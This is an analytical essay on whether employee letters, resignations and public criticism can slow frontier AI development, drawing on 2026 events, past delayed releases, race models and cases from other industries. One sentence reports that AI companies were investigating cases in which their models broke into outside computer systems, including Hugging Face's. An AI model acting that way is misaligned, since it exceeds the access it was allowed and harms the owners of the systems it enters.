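Many of the signatories were people who set the pace of AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Endorsing it required almost nothing of them, because the letter made demands only of the government. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the bosses among the signatories "could just stop". The letter cited competitive pressure as the obstacle to stopping.

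Employees did not always persuade their company. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories talked about little except doom.

The letter may still have helped staff who were already worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Employees who thought nobody else was concerned have more reason to speak after seeing a thousand colleagues sign, because they can expect support.

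Governments did little in the weeks that followed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, linked the letter to his proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were busy with other things and that the Senate was in recess until the 14th. Later that month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be a modest move towards the international effort the signatories wanted, but it would not give anyone a way to slow development, and there is no evidence that the letter led to it.

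One source, Nolan (2026), wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. But the companies were also investigating cases in which their models had broken into outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and these incidents would be reason enough to pause. The Associated Press described a narrower measure, a pause in some evaluations. In any case, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the letter.

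### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

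Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, though some reports called him a leading researcher. He told Mills that he left two months before he would have received his first shares (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, because nobody could accuse him of trying to raise Anthropic's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their shares. Coxon objected to where the race was leading, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead.

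Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier warnings of this kind had spread much less widely. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew about 6 million views. The software blogger paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's had 169 million by 13 September.

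Paddo thought the difference was that colleagues who still worked at the companies backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's support made it hard for the company to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled outsider. Good preparation may also have helped, since the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post.

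**Executives.** Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman agreed the same day. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The sequence suggests that the resignation influenced the executives, or at least the timing of their announcement. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and his essay gave other reasons for his change of mind. He also did not go as far as Coxon, who had said that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be needed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

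Within two days of the resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) found several new bipartisan efforts and renewed interest in older proposals, including Lieu's. The resignation was only one possible cause. In their letter, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the recent break-ins by AI agents to justify their push for a vote on testing AI systems.

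The momentum soon faded. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cited the leaders of those talks, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, as saying they had stalled by 29 September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In late November, Democrats demanded new restrictions in response to a new report of safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

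California's governor signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. The timing is weak evidence that the resignation led to the laws, because the legislature had to pass both bills before he could sign them.

### When cautious people leave

Resignations can also make a company less cautious. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which removes those most likely to complain. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers want a slower pace. If 15 of them resign, the share who want a slower pace falls from 30% to about 18%, or to 15% if the company replaces them with people who don't want one.

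The effect of a resignation also depends on where the researcher goes next. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so his skills stayed in frontier AI development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. That removes one researcher from the field, though a company that can hire thousands of people will probably replace him.

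Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the dangers but felt they had to win the race. This is the difference one would expect if worried researchers had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. But it is one person's impression, and the companies may have attracted different people from the start.

Critics remain at both companies despite the departures. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that the most senior employees at AI developers were the most worried. OpenAI's staff kept raising concerns after Leike and others left. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that employees had warned about weak oversight of model testing, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule.

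## Delayed releases and continued research

Developers that worry about criticism tend to hold back products while continuing the research behind them. Between 2019 and 2025, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each kept an AI product from the general public for at least nine months, and none of them stopped working on the underlying technology. Police facial recognition is a partial exception, because IBM reportedly stopped both researching and selling it, but its competitors carried on.

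Reputational pressure is likely to delay releases more than research. Outsiders can try a released product and blame the company for what the product does, but they may not hear about a training run until months after it ends. Postponing a release also usually costs less than interrupting research, since the developer still has the finished model and can sell it later, though it may lose some customers to rivals in the meantime.

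The evidence is also skewed because a cancelled launch makes the news, while a company that drops a research project for fear of bad publicity may never tell anyone. Known cases can show that research on a particular product continued, but they can't rule out that criticism ended other projects early.

### Google's chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started it as a side project, and the company described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted at least a limited release. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it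 into supporting Hitler.

The team kept working on the chatbot, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, joined the project. The researchers gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. A year later, Google considered releasing a version. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, said the company decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among staff.

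At first Google gave safety and fairness as its reasons for delaying releases. Current and former employees said that executives also worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the executive who led Google's AI work, told staff that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. These motives are hard to separate. For example, tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist, which could mislead users, embarrass Google and damage trust in its search engine.

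Google had more to lose than a start-up, which explains much of its caution. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, so a scandal that reduced revenue by even 1% would have cost it about $2.8 billion. A bad answer does much less damage to a start-up with few customers, and a good product can make it famous. According to Gizmodo, Google's executives drew the same contrast.

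ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and was an immediate success. In December, Google's executives issued a "Code Red" to focus on AI. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, they announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA. Google said there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reported that the company had lowered its standards for the launch, which made some staff uneasy.

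Chatbots had not become reliable in those ten weeks, and Google's own February preview contained factual errors. Releasing a flawed chatbot already put Google's reputation at risk before ChatGPT. The main change afterwards was that waiting could also hurt its reputation, by making the company look as if it had fallen behind.

Google delayed releasing a chatbot by up to three years, the time between the Meena paper and Bard. Fear of criticism probably accounts for only part of the delay, since Google maintained that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Google also lost two researchers when De Freitas and Shazeer, frustrated that they could not release their work, left in late 2021. They founded Character, which released its own chatbots in 2022.

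The effect on the field is less clear. Google's caution over products did not keep the technology from OpenAI, which used advances that Google had published. But ChatGPT's success set off a race, and a popular Google chatbot in 2021 might have started it sooner. If so, Google's caution slowed the field somewhat, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

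In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

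OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 because of its own concerns, so the case is better evidence about what a delay achieves than about whether critics can force one. MIT Technology Review reported that some outside AI researchers saw the delay as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language models, then trained and published a version of the full model while OpenAI was still withholding its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

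Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish his own version of the model on 1 July unless somebody showed him a convincing reason not to. After talking to researchers, he decided not to publish it. This is a clear case of persuasion, but his decision could not keep such a model from the public once the Brown students had decided to release theirs.

Some organisations copied OpenAI's caution about releasing models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hugging Face, which decided not to release some of its models, and the developers of GROVER, a similar system, who released theirs in steps. But OpenAI's staged release did not stop others from training bigger models. By August, the chip company Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times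 as many as the model OpenAI was withholding.

OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model by nine months, but it had already trained the model, and there is no sign that its later research slowed. In 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It went ahead partly to give developers an example of a complete staged release.

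### Microsoft Recall, 2024 to 2025

Microsoft changed its plans for Recall in response to criticism. It introduced the feature on 20 May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall regularly took screenshots and used AI to make them searchable. Microsoft planned to offer a preview to every buyer from 18 June.

Security researchers quickly found that Recall stored the text it read from the screen in a single database, so malicious software could steal a record of almost everything a person had typed or viewed. In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, Willison (2024) repeated the claim that two lines of code were enough to do this.

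On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the launch and said that volunteer testers would get it "in the coming weeks" (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). The testers waited until 22 November. Microsoft made Recall generally available on 25 April 2025, 311 days after the original date, and later in Europe.

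The redesign went well beyond the new default setting. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes these changes:

- Users can remove Recall from the computer completely.
- Recall encrypts its pictures and search index, and processes them in a protected area of memory that even an administrator cannot open.
- Users have to confirm their identity, normally with a face or fingerprint, before they can search.
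- A filter tries to avoid storing passwords and card numbers.
- An outside security company tested the design.

The critics had identified a flaw that engineers could reduce, which made it easier for Microsoft to make a concession than if they had objected to Recall as a whole. In April 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that a program could still extract sensitive data from Recall (OECD, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul*, 2026).

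Criticism delayed Recall's release by about ten months and led Microsoft's engineers to spend months on security. But that work was limited to one product, and Microsoft released the computers themselves on time. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its existing form but wanted to develop the idea further. It also reported that Microsoft's work on AI tools for Windows programmers was continuing as planned. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that by October Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a more limited app that searches only material the user adds by hand.

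There is no evidence that any of this affected the frontier of AI. Recall was a new use for existing technology, and no other developer needed it to make progress.

### Police facial recognition since 2020

Three large companies went further in June 2020 and gave up the police as customers for facial recognition software. Researchers had shown that the software made more mistakes on women with dark skin, and civil rights groups had spent years asking companies not to sell it to the police. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd then made those sales much harder to defend.

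IBM moved first, saying on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its software, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

The police had other suppliers, including the Japanese company NEC and the French company Idemia. Clearview AI, a start-up that matches faces against photographs copied from the internet, also kept selling to them. It said its database had grown from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to 30 billion in 2023, by which time American police had used it for almost a million searches. Clearview accepted one major restriction, as the result of a lawsuit. In 2022, it settled a case under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

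The three companies' promises have lasted in different ways:

- **Amazon** extended its ban in 2021 until further notice. The ban covers the police, and leaves room for other state customers. Leaked documents reportedly show that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said it could not see what customers did with its services.
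- **Microsoft** tied its promise to a national law, and campaigners in Congress are still trying to pass limits. In September 2026 five Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, as IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reported. Microsoft had meanwhile added a rule in 2024 against American police using its OpenAI cloud service for this purpose.
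- **IBM** returned to part of the business. In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that included matching faces. It said the system was not for mass surveillance.

The withdrawals had a lasting effect on sales to one kind of customer. IBM reportedly decided to stop research, which is the best evidence in these cases that criticism can affect development itself. IBM probably lost little, because it was not a leading supplier. Amazon and Microsoft could keep improving software that they still sold to others. The field also kept advancing, with the best systems in US government tests becoming more accurate after 2020.

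### What a delayed release is worth

When critics delay a release without slowing research, the public knows less about what developers have. For more than a year, most people knew LaMDA only from Google's descriptions and the two recorded conversations. Outsiders find flaws a company has missed, as they did with Recall, but usually only in software they can run. OpenAI reduced this problem with GPT-2 by giving four research organisations access to the unreleased model. One of them found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

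A developer can keep using a model that it withholds, for example to write code for the next one. It can even abandon a model's release and keep developing new ones, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Supporters of delay can reply that delaying a release still reduces revenue, use and imitation, all of which affect the pace of development. How much the lost revenue matters depends on the company. Alphabet could pay for chatbot research out of its advertising income, but a start-up may need sales, or at least a popular product, to raise money for its next model.

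Fewer users mean fewer chances for misuse, but also less experience for the developer to learn from. It is unclear how much harm the GPT-2 delay prevented. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, which could mean that the caution worked or that the danger was small.

Imitation is probably the most important of the three for the whole field. Google's reaction to ChatGPT shows how quickly a successful product can make a rival hurry. But keeping a model private does little to prevent copying if the developer has published the method, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. Partial access also risks a leak. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

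A delay is most likely to slow rivals when the developer hides both its method and how well the product works. Google tightened its rules on publishing research after ChatGPT appeared, which may have made its work harder to copy. The stricter rules also made it harder for outside scientists to judge how fast the technology was moving.

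## When rivals follow a cautious developer and when they do not

When one developer slows down in response to criticism, its rivals can slow down too, carry on as before, or try to overtake it. They have the most reason to slow down when the same audience can punish them for the same conduct and when they can check what the others are doing. The best evidence comes from supermarkets and chemical plants, because nobody has yet measured how rivals respond among AI developers.

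### A game between two developers

Suppose two equally matched developers each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better for the developer.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival slows | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both developers race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios made the same comparison in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, its report on the AI employees' letter.

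Suppose critics impose a reputational penalty *r* on a developer that races while the other slows. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *r*. If *r* is more than 1, a developer does better to slow when its rival slows, so mutual slowing becomes stable (neither side gains by changing course alone). But mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that slows while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1.

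Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each developer expects. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth (4 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing is better when

*p* > 1/*r*

With a penalty of 2, a developer needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will keep to the deal, and a penalty of 4 lowers that threshold to 25%. A conditional pledge can help by raising *p*, the developer's confidence in its rival. Without the penalty, the pledge would not help, because a developer could gain by breaking it even if it were certain that its rival would keep to the deal.

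Critics can also impose a penalty *r* on a company for racing, regardless of what its rival does. The payoffs from racing then become 4 − *r* and 1 − *r*. If *r* is above 1, slowing is always the better choice, so mutual racing is no longer stable. It therefore matters whether the public accepts a company's excuse that everyone else is racing. The penalty also has to exceed what the company gains by racing, which for a leading AI developer may be billions of dollars.

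A third developer that feels no penalty changes the result. Assume that a developer gets the payoffs in the right-hand column if any of its rivals races. The third developer always gains a point by racing, so it races. If critics penalise the other two for racing only when all their rivals are slowing, the penalty never applies and those two race as well. If critics penalise them whatever their rivals do, and *r* is above 1, they slow down and get 0 each, while the third developer gets 4 and moves in front.

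### How far the frontier slips

If the leader delays by *d* and its rivals carry on, the frontier is delayed, as before, by the smaller of *d* and the leader's lead, *L*. The payoffs do not show the length of this delay.

| Who delays | Delay | Lead | Frontier slips by | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 weeks | It stays ahead by about 7 weeks |
| The leader | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | It falls 3 months behind |
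| A developer that is not in front | Any | None | Nothing | It falls further behind |

A delay by the developer in second place can still matter later, because it lengthens the leader's lead and lets the leader delay longer without being overtaken. If several developers delay together, *L* becomes the gap between the leader and the most advanced developer outside the group.

The formula assumes that rivals carry on as before and do not learn from the leader. It also assumes that the leader delays its research as well as its release and does not make up the lost time afterwards, that everyone is heading for the same capability, and that the lead would otherwise have stayed the same.

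The last assumption is doubtful in AI, where developers study one another's products and published methods. If a follower can only copy the leader and always arrives three months later, a six-month delay by the leader delays both developers, and therefore the frontier, by the full six months. The formula therefore probably understates the effect of a delay when rivals learn from the leader.

### What models of a race add

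*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

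If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has the same chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of beating the others, but also raises the risk of disaster if it was going to win anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and greater enmity both lead to fewer precautions. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, which means that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety.

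| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example because a team that knows it has a close rival gains more by cutting corners. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

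Armstrong and colleagues did not include a reputational penalty. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, come closer to one. All three were working with OpenAI when they asked what would lead AI companies to keep investing in safety when rivals might not. They identified five conditions, which correspond to parts of the game above:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (a high *p*).
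- **Shared upside:** cooperating together is worth a lot (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates alone (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by defecting alone (the 4).
- **Shared downside:** everyone does badly if all defect (the 1).

Penalizing a company that races while its rival holds back reduces the advantage of defecting, and penalizing racing in every case also makes the outcome worse for both companies if both race. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each has more to gain by defecting and more reason to distrust the other. They use "cooperation" to mean responsible development, which may include delaying a release but does not require companies to stop competing.

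They are more hopeful about companies that deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two developers play the game above without any penalty, and each slows until the other races, then races in every later round. Slowing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three. The threat of racing in later rounds is useless if winning one round settles the whole race, and Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress in AI could make one round decisive.

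Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled reputation directly. Developers choose whether to make safe or unsafe products, and users can pay for news reports that identify the developer's choice correctly with probability *q*. If a share *x* of users follow these reports, safety pays when

*x* × (2*q* − 1) × value of a user's custom > extra cost of safety

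For example, if half of users follow reports that are right 90% of the time, developers will accept a safety cost of up to 40% of what a user's custom is worth. If the reports are right only half the time, developers will accept no extra cost. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, coverage also fails when it is unreliable or when either news or safety costs too much. Successful coverage may also lose its audience, because users have little reason to pay for warnings once every product is safe.

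Developers in this model do not gain by finishing ahead of one another, so it leaves out the race. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users can base their trust on a developer's past conduct, but developers also face institutional punishment, so the effect is not due to reputation alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people respond to a rival. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

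Contrary to the main predictions, players were about equally likely to choose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis found that an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although the evidence was weaker. If AI executives behave similarly, one company's caution could encourage another's, but a company that lost its lead by being cautious would be tempted to abandon caution. The players faced no critics, so the experiment cannot show whether reputational pressure would change their behavior.

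### Protests against Walmart and what Target did

*Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations* (Yue, Rao and Ingram, 2013) examines a case in which one company watched protests against another. Between 1998 and 2008, the American retailer Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores, faced 805 protests and opened 1,234 stores. Its rival Target proposed 1,110, faced 74 protests and opened 1,046. Target usually entered an area after Walmart, so it could see how the community had reacted.

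Protests did not simply scare Target away. It was more likely to propose a store where a larger share of Walmart's proposals had met protests. Its response depended on who was protesting and what they said:

- Protests by local groups discouraged Target, while protests led by unions made no clear difference. Yue and colleagues think that Target saw local groups as better evidence of what residents wanted.
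- Complaints specifically about Walmart encouraged Target, which could present itself as a better kind of shop.
- Complaints about large stores in general discouraged Target, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included the other types of protest. Campaigns to limit the size of stores by law were a stronger deterrent.
- Where Target had no local experience, it was less likely to propose a store if Walmart had often withdrawn after protests. This was the most reliable of the results.

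Single protests had small effects. In areas Target did not know, one local protest made it about 2 percentage points less likely to propose a store, and one protest with complaints about Walmart made it about 1.6 points more likely. Both effects were much weaker where Target had experience.

The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT followed the Walmart pattern, since criticism of OpenAI's conduct sent customers to Anthropic. A campaign against training more powerful models at all would give Anthropic less of an opening. The comparison is limited, though, because Target used the protests to learn whether a town would welcome its store, and an AI developer can learn little about demand for its next model from a protest outside a rival's office. A developer that gives up its place at the frontier also has no equivalent to Target's option of building somewhere else.

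### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Rivals sometimes respond to pressure by promising to improve together. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that all of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt.

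The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for plant size and the type of chemicals they made. Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved no faster afterwards. Some estimates showed members improving more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies.

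Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the Responsible Care programme worked. They measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others in the same business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the others about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Losses shrank after accidents at member companies, and they shrank as much for non-members as for members.

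The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Responsible Care seems to have reduced the damage to the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King suggest that companies limited the damage by communicating better with local people and officials, but did not measure how much each company communicated. Criticism may therefore fail to slow an industry down if companies respond with a joint programme that relieves the pressure on all of them and leaves their behaviour much the same.

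Pressure on the industry as a whole may have done more. Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). By then the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks.

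### Conditions for rivals to follow

Rivals have a reason to follow a cautious developer if they depend on the same people and those people object to something they all do. After Bhopal, chemical companies suffered for one another's accidents. Leading American AI companies are in a similar position because they all deal with the same recruits and officials. Facial recognition companies were much less equally exposed to such objections, and Clearview AI kept supplying the police after larger companies had withdrawn.

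**A small lead.** A developer that is only weeks ahead can slow the field by only weeks on its own, so the smaller the lead, the more a leader needs rivals to cooperate. A small lead could also help an agreement to last. If the leader cheats, a rival close behind can punish it by racing past, whereas a distant rival's threat to resume development is harmless. But the temptation that Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues describe is also greatest when developers are close together. It is not known which effect is larger for AI companies, so it is unclear whether a small lead makes cooperation more likely.

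A developer will not slow down for long if it suspects that its rivals are secretly racing, so each needs to see whether the others are keeping their promises. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes effective industry programmes as ones that often use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The American nuclear industry's safety institute, for example, twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Telling rivals how capable a developer's AI systems are could make the race worse, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. But it is hard to check compliance in AI without revealing capability, because an inspector who checks whether a company has paused training may also learn how far it has got.

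Public pressure is more likely to slow a technology when few developers are beyond its reach, because one capable developer that ignores the critics can be enough to limit the delay. If that developer is close behind the leader, progress at the frontier will not slow for long even if all the others pause.

### Developers in China

China is the usual example of this last problem. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to Chinese developers, whose openly available models are closing the gap, as Axios reported. President Trump used the same argument against the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

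The strength of the argument that an American pause would let China catch up depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the best Chinese developer is six months behind and continues at the same pace. If all American developers delayed by four months, the frontier would slip by four months and they would still be two months ahead. If they delayed by a year, the frontier would slip by only six months, because the Chinese developer would take the lead at that point, and the Americans would end up six months behind. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one, although even a short pause uses up some of the lead. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, they would also slow down during the pause, and the Americans would lose less of their lead.

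Chinese developers have to satisfy somewhat different people than American developers do. A protest in San Francisco or a resignation from Anthropic is unlikely to lose a company in Beijing many customers or recruits. Chinese companies have to satisfy above all their own government, which can hold back a chatbot by refusing to approve it. Because this is legal control rather than reputational pressure, campaigners abroad would have to persuade the Chinese government, or persuade their own governments to negotiate with it.

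In its first official response, in September 2026, Beijing described the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar reported in *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had given the ministry something to object to, because it argued for slowing down but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

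Guo objected to how the Americans had made their case and did not rule out a joint slowdown. The statement is also weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do, because it came from a ministry rather than a company. But it suggests low trust. A government that sees a proposed slowdown as a way to preserve America's lead has little reason to believe that American companies would keep to it. In the game above, a developer with that little trust in its rivals races unless it expects a heavy penalty for racing.

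## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, won one of the clearest victories over a profitable technology. Between 1996 and 1999 they helped turn European shoppers, supermarkets and governments against GM food, and field trials in Europe soon fell by almost four-fifths. Farmers in the Americas planted the crops anyway. The campaign clearly limited the use of GM crops in Europe, but the evidence that it slowed the technology's development is weaker and mostly concerns crops designed to taste better, keep longer or be more nutritious.

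### How Europe stopped approving new crops

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification, and Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990. Green parties and other activists criticised the technology for years with little effect.

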